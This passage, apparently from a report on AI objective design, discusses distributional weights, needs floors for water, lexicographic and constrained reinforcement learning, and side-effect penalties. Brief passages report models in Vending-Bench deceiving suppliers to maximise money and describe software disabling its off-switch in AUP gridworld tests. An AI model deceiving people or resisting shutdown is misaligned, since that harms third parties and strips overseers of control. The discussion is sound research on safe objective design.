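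The inferred weights depend on several choices by the analyst. If consumption is measured in pesos instead of logarithms, the weight on indigenous households becomes positive but remains small. The full method also needs a characteristic that affects how much a household gains but that the programme's designers did not care about for its own sake. Björkegren and colleagues use details of the ages and sexes of household members, so the estimates would be wrong if officials favoured, say, households with elderly men.

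Even accurate estimates would describe what the policy did, which may differ from what anyone intended. Officials in 1997 did not know which families would gain most. The method is therefore more useful for checking a policy than for supplying an optimiser's weights. An official who sees the −0.17 can decide whether to change the ranking, but an optimiser that copied it would pursue what may have been a mistake.

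### Learning weights from people's judgements

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask how many judgements a system would need to see before it could imitate the person making them. They assume that this person ranks outcomes by a weighted power mean,

M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p),

where u₁ to u_d are the utilities of d people, w₁ to w_d are their weights, and p describes the attitude to inequality. At p = 1, this is the weighted average. As p falls, people who are worse off count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity only the worst-off person matters. With equal weights, p = 1/2 ranks plans in the same order as the sum of square roots, and p = 0 gives Nash welfare.

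A few comparisons can narrow p down considerably. Someone who gives Ann and Ben equal weight and prefers plan Y to plan X must have a p below about 0.71. If they also prefer Y to Z, their p must be above about −0.99.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the system is given the weights and only has to learn p, the number of comparisons it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of people. If it must learn the weights too, the number grows with d log d, where d is the number of people. Going from 18 people to 180 multiplies the requirement by about 1.8 in the first case and 18 in the second. If the judge gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, the system needs about four times as many comparisons as it would if the judge made no mistakes.

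Pardeshi and colleagues tested an algorithm using data from a US non-profit that delivers donated food. Earlier research had modelled how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations rated the possible destinations for a donation. They chose a value of p and a random set of weights, used them to generate artificial judgements, and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. It came closer when there were more judgements and the errors in them were smaller, but it estimated p less accurately when p was negative. This is a drawback because negative values represent strong concern for the worst off.

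The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a welfare function that exists, but not that real officials have one, since no person made the judgements it learned from. The method also takes everyone's utilities as given, although estimating them on a common scale may be the hardest part. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that their utility estimates are not completely accurate and that the algorithm could need too much computation to run for a whole country. A hospital or charity could more realistically ask a panel to compare a few dozen cases, fit p and the weights to the panel's answers, and show the panel what those answers imply before any software uses them.

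### Voting on results

A designer can also skip the welfare function and ask people to vote on the outcomes that different rules produce. At DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested this with a four-player game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each of ten rounds, the players decided how many of their coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three received the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10.

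Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three standard rules would divide it.

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

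Under the third rule, the richest player gets back half of what they put in, so they have little reason to contribute again. *Deep mechanism design* explains that paying people in proportion to their contributions instead widens the gap between players, which the poorer majority dislikes.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained an AI system to design a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. Finally, 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and one of the standard rules, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment in proportion to coins, and 54.5% against payment in proportion to the share contributed. It broadly followed that last rule but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

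Two further tests suggest that the data on human behaviour mattered. In the first, a rule designed for simulated players who cared only about their own earnings paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, everyone was worse off, and 57.2% of people preferred the original AI rule. In the second, 61 former players trained for about an hour to divide the fund and earned £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 people who played under both the AI's rule and these human referees, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule.

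The AI's advantage disappeared where inequality was greatest. In games where the richest player had 10 coins and the others had only 2 or 4, the AI's rule won 47.4% of votes against the third rule, which was not reliably different from an even split.

Voting corrects a basic fault of willingness to pay by giving everyone the same influence whatever their income. But it ignores how much each voter has at stake, so three people who each gain a coin can outvote one who loses ten. In this game, the richest player could limit such losses by refusing to contribute, whereas a sick minority could not protect itself this way in a vote on hospital budgets. The players had also experienced both rules before they voted. When people vote on an untried plan, an optimiser seeking their votes could win them by making the plan look better than it is.

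### Helping the poorest or those who gain most

Weights also affect whether aid should go to the people who have least or to those it would help most. In Mexico, these aims conflicted little for indigenous households, which the programme favoured and which gained more from it. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) examined a charity's cash transfers in Kenya, where the two aims could conflict. They used machine learning to predict how deprived each household was and how much it would gain. They found that choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive under standard social welfare functions, unless the person choosing was "extremely redistributive".

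A large difference in gains can outweigh a difference in need. Suppose one household consumes €100 a month and a grant would raise this by €4, while another consumes €200 and would gain €10, perhaps because it can invest the money in a small business. The poorer household's weight is 2^η times the richer one's, so it should get the grant only if 2^η is more than 2.5, or η is above about 1.32. The grant would therefore go to the richer household under the UK's value of 1.3, but to the poorer one under the withdrawn US value of 1.4.

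When the official values of η lead to opposite choices, the designer should acknowledge that the decision is close and not let the second decimal place settle it. Haushofer and colleagues also report, in a 2022 version of the paper, that simpler prediction models could lead a planner to different conclusions, so an error in the estimated gains can matter as much as the choice of weights.

The Kenyan result is a good reason to measure what aid achieves, not just who is poor. It is a weaker guide when the poorer household is close to starvation, because an extra €4 of food may keep someone alive. If that person's gain has only a finite weight, a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh their survival, unless the designer also sets a minimum that the optimiser may not trade away.

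## Protecting survival and basic needs with minimum levels

A needs floor is a minimum level of an essential good, such as water or medicine, that an optimiser must secure for each person. Distributional weights alone cannot guarantee this minimum because they are finite, so even tiny gains can outweigh a death if enough people receive them.

Suppose one person dies, so their welfare falls from 25 to 0, while everyone else has a welfare of 100 and gains 0.1, perhaps from slightly quicker deliveries. A utilitarian optimiser accepts this once more than 250 people gain. A prioritarian optimiser that maximises the sum of the square roots of welfare accepts it once 1,001 people gain, because the death subtracts 5 from the sum and each small gain adds about 0.005. If a delivery company's million customers each gained this much, both optimisers would accept the death.

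People accept some trades of this kind, such as keeping a road open for convenience even though somebody may die on it. But everyone who uses the road shares the risk and the benefit, whereas a plan that cuts off one household's water to make car washes cheaper puts the whole loss on people who gain nothing.

### The case for putting needs first

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue calls a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. Physical security is an example, since someone who expects a beating for attending a meeting does not really enjoy a right to assemble. Shue argues that subsistence is basic for the same reason, so anyone who thinks people have rights should accept a right to subsistence. In *Poverty and Rights*, Nickel quotes Shue's list of what subsistence includes: unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal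 preventive health care. A designer could use this list to decide which goods need minimum levels.

On Shue's account, enjoying a right means having a guarantee against standard threats. Critics can object that subsistence is not strictly necessary for other rights, since hungry people do vote and pray, but whoever controls a hungry person's food can also influence how they vote. *Henry Shue on Basic Rights* argues that the critics Thomas Pogge, Michael Payne and Andrew Cohen have misread Shue, and defends basic rights as the minimum that human dignity requires. If Shue is right, an optimiser that leaves everyone with enough water this year has still not done what it should if nothing prevents it from cutting someone off next year.

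Sufficientarianism reaches a similar conclusion without relying on rights. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes the basic idea as a special level of wellbeing below which people get at least some priority over those above it. This wording allows the priority to be finite, so a sufficientarian need not hold that needs always come first.

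Frankfurt also questioned the assumption behind distributional weights that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. In *Is Harry Frankfurt's “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, Chung (2016) explains that some goods have thresholds at which utility jumps. If a person needs five units of food to live, the fifth is worth far more than the fourth. A floor at five units would account for this jump, which a weight that changes smoothly with income would miss.

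### When absolute priority demands too much

Lexical priority is the strictest way to put needs first. The optimiser ranks plans by how well they meet needs and uses everything else only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts by the second letter only when words share the first.

The usual objection to giving survival strict priority is that it can use up all available resources for tiny gains. A city that did this would have to close its schools and libraries whenever the money could keep one dying patient alive for another hour. There is nearly always another treatment to try, so the city might never fund education. John Rawls, who gave basic liberties lexical priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), conceded that such an order is at best an approximation.

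Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories giving one value absolute priority over others risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If the rule forbids any chance of leaving a household without water, it forbids almost every plan, because pipes can always burst. If it forbids only harm that is certain, it almost never applies. A limit in between, say 1%, avoids both results, but whether plans pass then depends on whether they are assessed separately or together. Two independent plans that each carry a 0.8% risk pass separately, but together they carry a risk of about 1.6% and fail. A designer can reduce this problem by limiting each household's total risk over a year and counting every decision towards that limit, although the choice of a year is itself arbitrary.

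A related objection, the sequence argument, is about where to draw the line. Many small steps lie between dying of thirst and having a dusty car, and at each one it seems that enough of the milder harm could outweigh a little of the worse one. Together, the steps suggest that enough dusty cars could outweigh a death. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* offers a formal result to show that the argument is invalid, so a lexical view need not contain a sudden break. But a floor written into software does have a sharp cutoff, even though a household with 19.9 units is hardly worse off than one with 20.

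An optimiser that gives priority to an outcome nobody can fully secure, such as staying alive, may never turn to other aims. If the priority is instead a fixed minimum, such as 20 units of water per household, the optimiser can reach it and then pursue those aims. But the same amount for every household is not enough for people with unusual needs, such as someone on home dialysis.

### Four ways to write a floor

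Suppose three households would pay €10, €3 and €1 for each unit of water, however much they already have. The third household would pay only €1 because it is poor. With 100 units available, an optimiser that maximises money gives all of them to the first household, for a total of €1,000.

Now suppose each household needs 20 units. A hard constraint restricts the optimiser to allocations that give everyone at least that much. It gives the second and third households 20 units each and the first household the other 60, which is worth

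60 × €10 + 20 × €3 + 20 × €1 = €680.

The second household's floor has a shadow price of €7, because raising it by one unit moves that unit from a household that would pay €10 to one that would pay €3. The third household's floor has a shadow price of €9. Securing 20 units for each of them therefore lowers total willingness to pay by 20 × €7 + 20 × €9 = €320, from €1,000 to €680. Welfare may well rise despite this loss if the first household would have used its last 40 units to fill a swimming pool.

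A lexical order gives the same allocation here. The optimiser first minimises the total shortfall below 20 units, which can be brought to zero, and then picks the most valuable allocation with no shortfall.

A penalty subtracts money from the objective for every unit a household is short. It protects a household only if it exceeds the shadow price of that household's floor. With a penalty of €8 per missing unit, the optimiser leaves the second household at 20 units, since taking a unit would gain only €7. But it takes all the third household's water, because each unit gains €9. A penalty of €10 would protect both households until the first one became richer and offered €12.

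The designer could instead make the penalty steeper as the shortfall grows. If the penalty in euros equals the square of the number of missing units, the second household ends up 3.5 units short and the third 4.5. This prevents very large shortfalls but allows small ones, because the first fraction of a missing unit adds almost nothing to the penalty. Multiplying the penalty by 100 would shrink the shortfalls to a hundredth of their size.

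The last form, the Stone–Geary function, comes from research on household budgets. Roy Geary derived it, and Richard Stone first estimated the demand equations that follow from it in 1954. In its original use, it describes one consumer buying several goods. Applied to several households sharing one good, it is

U = Σ βᵢ ln(xᵢ − γᵢ),

where xᵢ is household i's water, γᵢ is the amount it needs for subsistence, and βᵢ is the weight on what it gets beyond that. At the maximum, one more unit must add the same amount to U whichever household receives it, so βᵢ/(xᵢ − γᵢ) is equal for all of them. With a total supply of X, this gives

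xᵢ = γᵢ + (βᵢ/Σβ) × (X − Σγ).

Each household gets its subsistence amount plus a share of the rest in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, each gets 20 + 40/3 = 33.3 units. As a household's supply falls towards 20, the logarithm falls without limit, so no gain to anyone else can justify reducing that household's supply to 20.

| Form | First household | Second | Third | Willingness to pay |
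|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise money | 100 | 0 | 0 | €1,000 |
| Hard constraint or lexical order | 60 | 20 | 20 | €680 |
| Penalty of €8 per missing unit | 80 | 20 | 0 | €860 |
| Penalty equal to the squared shortfall | 68 | 16.5 | 15.5 | €745 |
| Stone–Geary, equal weights | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | €467 |
| Stone–Geary, weights of 10, 3 and 1 | 48.6 | 28.6 | 22.9 | €594 |

The hard constraint is the easiest form to explain and check, but it values extra water for a household with exactly 20 units only at the euro or so the household could pay. Stone–Geary also divides the surplus, but the designer must choose weights that determine whose gains count most. If the designer bases them on willingness to pay, the first household gets more than twice as much as the third. Designers can build the first two forms into AI systems with constrained and lexicographic learning algorithms.

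### When there is not enough for everyone

Suppose a drought cuts the supply to 50 units. The three floors add up to 60, so no allocation satisfies the hard constraint, and a standard solver will report that the problem has no solution. Stone–Geary fails too, because it takes the logarithm of each household's supply minus its floor of 20 units. At least one household must get less than 20, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

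The lexical order still selects an allocation, though perhaps not one its designer intended. As long as nobody gets more than 20 units, the total shortfall is 10 however the optimiser shares out the water. It therefore breaks the tie by willingness to pay, and the poorest household bears the entire shortfall. The result is worse still if the first aim is to leave as few households as possible below 20. The optimiser can bring two households up to the floor, but the remaining 10 units are too few to bring up the third, so it sells them to the first.

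| Rule | First household | Second | Third | Households with at least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | none |
| Smallest total shortfall, then money | 20 | 20 | 10 | two |
| Fewest households below 20, then money | 30 | 20 | 0 | two |

If the designer does not write a separate rule for shortage, the optimiser either returns an error or allocates the water by a tie-break. The main options for that rule are to share the water equally or to save as many households as possible.

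Equal shares leave nobody out, are easy to check, and give no advantage to the rich. They make sense if people can live below the floor for a while, as they often can when the floor includes water for washing, but they are disastrous if people below the floor die. In Frankfurt's example, ten people each need five units to survive, and there are only 40 units. If everyone gets four, they all die, although the same supply could keep eight people alive.

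Saving as many as possible avoids that result but requires someone to choose who goes without. A lottery would give each of the three households a two-in-three chance of getting 20 units, regardless of wealth. The losing household could still get the remaining 10 units, which might keep its members alive until help arrives. Officials could instead put households with babies or sick people first, but they would need reliable information and a way to hear appeals.

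The number of people an optimiser saves also depends on where the floor is set. For Frankfurt, a person has enough when it is reasonable for them to be content with what they have, which is a higher standard than bare survival. In Chung's modified version of the ten-person example, everyone still needs five units to live, but they need 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units respectively to be reasonably content. Giving enough to as many people as possible means supplying the first six, which uses all 40 units and lets the other four die. With the floor at five units, only two would die. Chung concludes that sufficientarians can avoid such results only by giving some priority to people who are worse off, which many of them had hoped to do without.

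A designer can handle this by setting two minimum levels. Suppose the 20 units cover a decent life and 15 are enough to survive. With 50 units available, equal shares of 16.7 keep all three households alive, so there is no reason to abandon anyone. If the supply fell to 40, equal shares would be 13.3, too little for anyone to survive. The optimiser should then switch to a lottery for two 15-unit shares and give the remaining 10 units to the household that lost.

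### Satisficing between social and planetary limits

Some researchers want to abandon maximising altogether in favour of satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon used in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) give the word a more demanding meaning. They use it for meeting several thresholds at once, without letting a surplus in one make up for a shortfall in another or pushing any single goal to the extreme.

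Their thresholds come from the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a social foundation of needs such as health, education and energy. Its outer ring is an ecological ceiling, a set of limits on pressures such as climate change and water use. O'Neill and colleagues would direct AI development towards the space between the rings. They also see the Doughnut as a way to apply *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that AI development should support the stability of the planet.

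O'Neill and colleagues illustrate the approach with an imaginary future in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. AI also reduces land conversion and nutrient pollution but adds to climate change and water use. This future could count as progress under a weighted sum if the gains were large enough. Under their definition of satisficing, it fails because several thresholds remain unmet, regardless of how it does on the others.

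In the water example, an ecological ceiling would limit the total amount the households may take from the river. If the river needs 30 of the 100 units, the households can take 70, which covers their floors of 20 each with 10 left over. If the river needs 45, they can take only 55, which is less than the 60 their floors require. The ceiling and the floors then cannot all be met, and satisficing does not determine which should be relaxed.

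That conflict already exists in practice. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. In 2018, Daniel O'Neill and three other researchers compared about 150 countries and found none that met its people's basic needs at a level of resource use that the whole world could sustain. Better technology or different institutions might make it possible to stay between the rings. Until then, an AI system told to do so would need a rule for choosing which threshold to miss.

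The 2026 paper argues more broadly that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will itself learn to pursue growth, possibly at humanity's expense. This is the economic alignment problem of its title. The remedies it proposes include caps on energy use by data centres, budgets for computing power, taxes on environmental damage and non-profit ownership of AI laboratories. The caps address the rebound effect, in which more efficient production leads people to produce and consume more, so resource use falls less than expected or even rises.

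No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared in print, but critics have attacked several of the ideas it relies on. The economist Branko Milanovic argues that ending poverty without growth would require income cuts that voters in rich countries would never accept. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth in 2024 and judged that almost 90% offered opinion instead of analysis. O'Neill and colleagues can answer Milanovic in part, since they object to growth as a goal in wealthy countries and favour large-scale redistribution, but their proposal then depends heavily on politics.

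Research on AI safety suggests that a system trying to give everyone enough might still use too many resources, though O'Neill and colleagues find it hard to imagine one turning into Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that converts all matter, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also considers an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using up resources to check. Similarly, a water system told to keep every household above 20 units might hoard water against ever less likely droughts. A ceiling on total use would help, as would accepting a small, stated risk of missing the minimum.

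The claim that growth-oriented economies will produce growth-seeking AI is also untested. Commercial pressure does affect which products companies build, and models in Vending-Bench deceived suppliers when told to maximise a bank balance. But that goal came from their instructions, so the test does not show that a model told to do something else would absorb the goals of the surrounding economy.

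O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI might let planners allocate goods by need instead of price, because they would no longer lack computing power. But Hayek's objection was mainly about information. Even with faster computers, someone would still have to find out that one household has a well and another has a newborn baby.

### How to set a floor, and who should do it

Before setting a floor, a designer has to distinguish a need from the things that satisfy it. Human and Watkins (2022) define a need as something necessary for a person, group or society to function well, and a satisfier as whatever meets it. Nutrition is a need, and bread and rice are two of its satisfiers. With a floor on tap water, water may be wasted on a household that has its own well, while a household with contaminated pipes may still lack safe water. A floor on the need itself avoids both mistakes,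 but it is harder to measure whether that floor has been met.

Human and Watkins call for "needs-aware" AI, meaning systems whose designers define needs explicitly, measure them and use them to judge success. They describe most current AI as needs-blind because it serves people's needs mainly as a by-product of commercial aims. They acknowledge that researchers do not agree on what a need is, with at least five interpretations in health care alone. They also note that an AI system might infer from someone's behaviour that it has met a need when the person disagrees. The article sets an agenda without offering a method, so it does not give designers a number to use.

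Minimum levels can be based on physical requirements. The Sphere standards, which aid agencies follow in emergencies, set a minimum of 15 litres of water per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing. That is a reasonable basis for a survival floor, adjusted for heat, illness and household size.

Minimum levels can also be estimated from spending data. Garcia-Valiñas, Athukorala and colleagues, in *Nondiscretionary residential water use*, use a Stone–Geary function to estimate how much water households use regardless of price or income. Their estimate of this minimum changes with people's habits, which limits its value as a measure of need. A family used to long showers may hardly respond to a higher price, and a designer who used its estimated minimum as a floor would guarantee that family more water than one that had learned to manage with little.

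A floor can also be based on what people should be able to do. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, hold that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure that stops them from succeeding in central parts of life. This standard would set the floor well above survival, since someone who spends hours a day fetching water is alive but has little time for school or work.

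A South African case shows how much the choice of a minimum can matter and how hard it is to decide who should set it. From 2001, the government's policy was to give each household 6,000 litres of free water a month, or 25 litres a day for each of eight people. If 16 people share the connection, each gets only 12.5 litres. Residents of Phiri, in Soweto, sued the city of Johannesburg for more. One court ordered 50 litres per person per day, and an appeal court reduced this to 42. In 2009 the Constitutional Court overturned both orders, holding that the policy was reasonable and that setting the amount was mainly the government's job.

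The court had a good reason to defer to officials, who answer to voters and have to pay for water out of the same budget as clinics and roads. But wealthy voters may not care much about a minimum that only poor households rely on. O'Neill and colleagues would have communities decide what counts as enough through public deliberation, such as citizens' assemblies. Human and Watkins also want people from many backgrounds, including specialists in needs, to set the agenda before AI developers do it by default.

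These roles are compatible if each group handles the questions it knows most about. Doctors and engineers can say how much water prevents illness, and people who live near the minimum can describe what managing on that amount is like. An elected body can then choose the level, and courts can hear complaints from people it has overlooked. The company that runs the optimiser should not set the minimum alone, because it pays for it and so has a reason to set it low.

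Whoever sets the floor should also see the shadow prices. In the water example, raising the floor from 20 units to 21 would reduce the total by €16 (€7 + €9). A panel could then ask what the first household would have done with the two units it would lose, and what one more unit would mean to each of the other two households.

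## Building the added values into the optimiser

After deciding what to measure, how to weight people's gains and which minimum levels to protect, a designer still has to express those decisions as an objective that software can use. How to do this depends on whether the designer can name and measure the missing attributes. If they can, they need to combine several numbers sensibly; otherwise, the optimiser needs a way to avoid harming things that nobody has listed.

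Many of the methods come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. A policy is the rule the software learns for choosing an action in each situation.

### Weighted sums and balanced outcomes

The simplest method adds up the attributes after multiplying each by a weight:

score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ measures an attribute and wᵢ is its weight. The €13 that the parcel company's planner adds to the cost of a night trip is a weight of this kind. The designer has to choose an exchange rate between attributes, and the optimiser then applies that rate however much of an attribute it gives up.

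A weighted sum can also miss balanced outcomes. Suppose a factory has three possible plans, each scored from 0 to 10 for output and for the health of the river beside it.

| Plan | Output | River | Average (equal weights) | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.16 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.16 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.47 |

No choice of weights makes plan C win. If output has weight w and the river has weight 1 − w, plan A scores 1 + 9w, plan B scores 10 − 9w, and plan C always scores 5. The better of A and B always scores at least 5.5. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the choice from plan B, which strongly favours the river, to plan A, which strongly favours output, without selecting the compromise, plan C, at any point.

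This happens because C lies below the straight line between A and B on a graph of the two attributes. In the recommender system with four attributes, the possible states curve outward, and equal weights on all four lead to the balanced state (5, 5, 5, 5). The problem therefore arises mainly when there are only a few options, or when a compromise has drawbacks of its own.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018) that designers should keep such attributes separate instead of reducing them to a single reward from the start. A concave function, which gives less credit for each additional unit of an attribute, can combine them later. The square roots in the table are an example, and they select plan C.

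In 2023, Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas proposed a function that weights losses much more heavily than gains. A gain of u counts as ln(1 + u), and a loss of u counts as 1 − e^u. If a plan raises output by 5 and lowers the river's health by 3, its score is 1.8 − 19.1 = −17.3, so the optimiser rejects it, although a plain sum would be +2. If the river loses only 0.5, the score is 1.79 − 0.65 = 1.14, and the optimiser accepts the plan. In small simulated worlds, software using this function learned faster than an earlier method from Vamplew's group on three of four tasks.

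To use a concave function, the designer must choose a curve, a zero point, and whether the optimiser applies the curve before or after averaging. A factory that alternated yearly between plans A and B would average 5.5 for both attributes. The square roots of those averages add up to 4.69, which is higher than plan C's score, even though the river would spend every other year at 1. Taking square roots each year and then averaging gives 4.16, which is lower than plan C's score. If one bad year could kill the fish, the designer should apply the curve to each year separately.

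### Constraints with a learned price

A constraint is more suitable when the designer knows the minimum level but not what it is worth. The optimiser maximises f(x) subject to g(x) ≥ b, where b might be a household's needs floor. A common method, the Lagrangian, turns the constraint into a price λ that the software learns:

L = f(x) + λ(g(x) − b).

The software looks for the x that maximises L. After each attempt, it adds a small multiple of b − g(x) to λ, without letting λ fall below zero. λ therefore rises while the household has less than the minimum amount of water and falls while it has more. If the process settles, λ equals the constraint's shadow price. This method avoids a weakness of fixed penalties, which stop protecting a poor household when someone else offers more than the penalty.

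The usual failure is that the constraint holds only on average. Suppose a utility has 100 units of water a week for two households, one of which would pay €10 a unit and the other €1. The poorer household's floor is 20 units a week. The software gives each week's water to the household with the higher value per unit, after adding λ to the poorer household's €1. λ starts at €5.50, rises by 5 cents for each unit the household receives below the floor, and falls by 5 cents for each unit above it. The poorer household gets nothing for four weeks while λ climbs to €9.50. In the fifth week it gets all 100 units, and λ drops back to €5.50. The household averages 20 units a week but has no water in four weeks out of five.

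A conventional solver would handle this example correctly, because it can apply the floor to each week. Reinforcement learning is used for problems too complicated for such a solver, but its constraints often apply to expected totals. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) mention methods that limit the worst cases instead, and these methods suit survival needs better.

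### Learning to put one objective first

Skalse and colleagues developed algorithms that learn to follow a lexicographic order, using each lower-ranked reward only to break ties. For each reward, the software learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), the total future reward it expects after taking action a in situation s. It keeps only the actions for which

Q₁(s, a) ≥ (the highest Q₁ available in s) − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance, and then picks the one with the highest Q₂.

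Suppose Q₁ measures how well an action meets needs, Q₂ measures income, and τ is 0.1. Three actions have Q₁ values of 10, 9.95 and 9, and Q₂ values of 0, 50 and 1,000. The software discards the third action and chooses the second. A weighted sum would choose the third unless a unit of Q₁ counted at least 1,000 times as much as a unit of Q₂.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this method finds the right policy if there are finitely many situations and actions, the software keeps trying every action in every situation, and the tolerance τ is smaller than the gap between any two actions' values. Designers usually can't know that gap beforehand. If τ is larger, the total loss on the first reward can reach τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to future rewards. With a τ of 0.1 and a γ of 0.99, small losses at each decision could add up to 10.

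A second version adjusts the policy directly and uses Lagrange multipliers. It requires each higher-ranked reward to stay within τ of the best level the software has reached, so the designer does not need to know in advance what level is possible.

The researchers compared their algorithms with three constrained-learning methods in simulations, running each algorithm ten times. In a pole-balancing task, one lexicographic algorithm earned the highest reward among those that learned fairly safe behaviour. In a grid with dangerous squares, the same algorithm was the safest but never earned any reward, a typical failure of strict priority. Two other lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as most of their rivals and earned more.

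The third task was to drive a car through a busy junction. Every algorithm collided about as often as a driver choosing actions at random, but they got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" in such cases by improving the second objective. That would be the wrong response for a needs floor, because software that cannot learn to keep households supplied with water should stop and alert someone instead of getting better at selling it. The algorithms also do not guarantee safety while they are learning, so a designer should train them in simulation first.

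### Penalties for side effects

All the methods so far need a measure of each value. Side-effect penalties are for cases where the designer cannot list everything that matters but wants the optimiser to disturb the world as little as its task allows. The reward becomes

task reward − β × (distance from a baseline state),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a robot should walk around a vase but still break eggs when asked for an omelette. A suitable penalty outweighs the few seconds that a robot saves by knocking over the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

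The choice of baseline can create new problems. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. When the baseline was the starting state, the software took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, because eating it would change that state. When the baseline was what would have happened had the software never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break. They avoided both problems by comparing the effects of each action, including later ones, with those of doing nothing at that moment.

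They measure distance by relative reachability, which is the average loss in how easily the software could still reach each possible state:

distance = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0).

R is 1 for a state that the software can reach at once and falls towards 0 as the time needed to reach the state increases. With a suitable baseline, software using this measure avoided the unwanted behaviour in all three main gridworlds. The measure isn't practical to compute exactly in anything larger, because that requires comparing every pair of states.

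Relative reachability also values damage in a way few people would choose. Suppose a room's state consists only of which of its ten vases are intact, and time does not matter. Breaking the first vase makes half of all states unreachable and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001. If the vases were a region's ten wells, destroying the last one would add the smallest penalty, which is the opposite of how people value essentials. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by importance, but a designer who could do that would already know much of what was missing from the objective.

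### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of other goals that the software might have had. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define its reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is how well the software could do on auxiliary goal i. Damaged factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have written down. The auxiliary goals can therefore be random.

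The researchers tested AUP in five gridworlds. The software had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing its rescue of a vase, and blocking a pallet on its way to a worker. The full version of AUP passed all five tests, while relative reachability with a weaker baseline failed two. AUP's penalty on increases in ability, as well as decreases, mattered in the off-switch test. Software that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so penalising only decreases does not discourage avoiding shutdown.

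*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The reward did not depend on the green cells, and disturbing them counted as a side effect. With a single auxiliary goal, AUP earned 98% as much reward as a standard learning algorithm and caused just over half as many side effects. It earned more reward and caused fewer side effects than the standard algorithm where new cells appeared at random, but cut side effects by only a quarter where the task was to remove cells.

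SafeLife is much larger than the gridworlds, but it is still a game. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced it, called side effects a large and unsolved problem.

Choosing λ is difficult. In the gridworlds, the software never finished its task if λ was above 1, because finishing ended its ability to pursue any other goal, and the penalty for that outweighed the reward. In SafeLife, it stopped moving at high values of λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use, and gives guarantees on how often violations occur.

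AUP also discourages improvements. An optimiser meant to extend a town's water supply should change what people can do, and a penalty on all large changes makes that harder. The method suits a cleaning robot or a maintenance program better than one that plans public services.

### Counting other people's prospects

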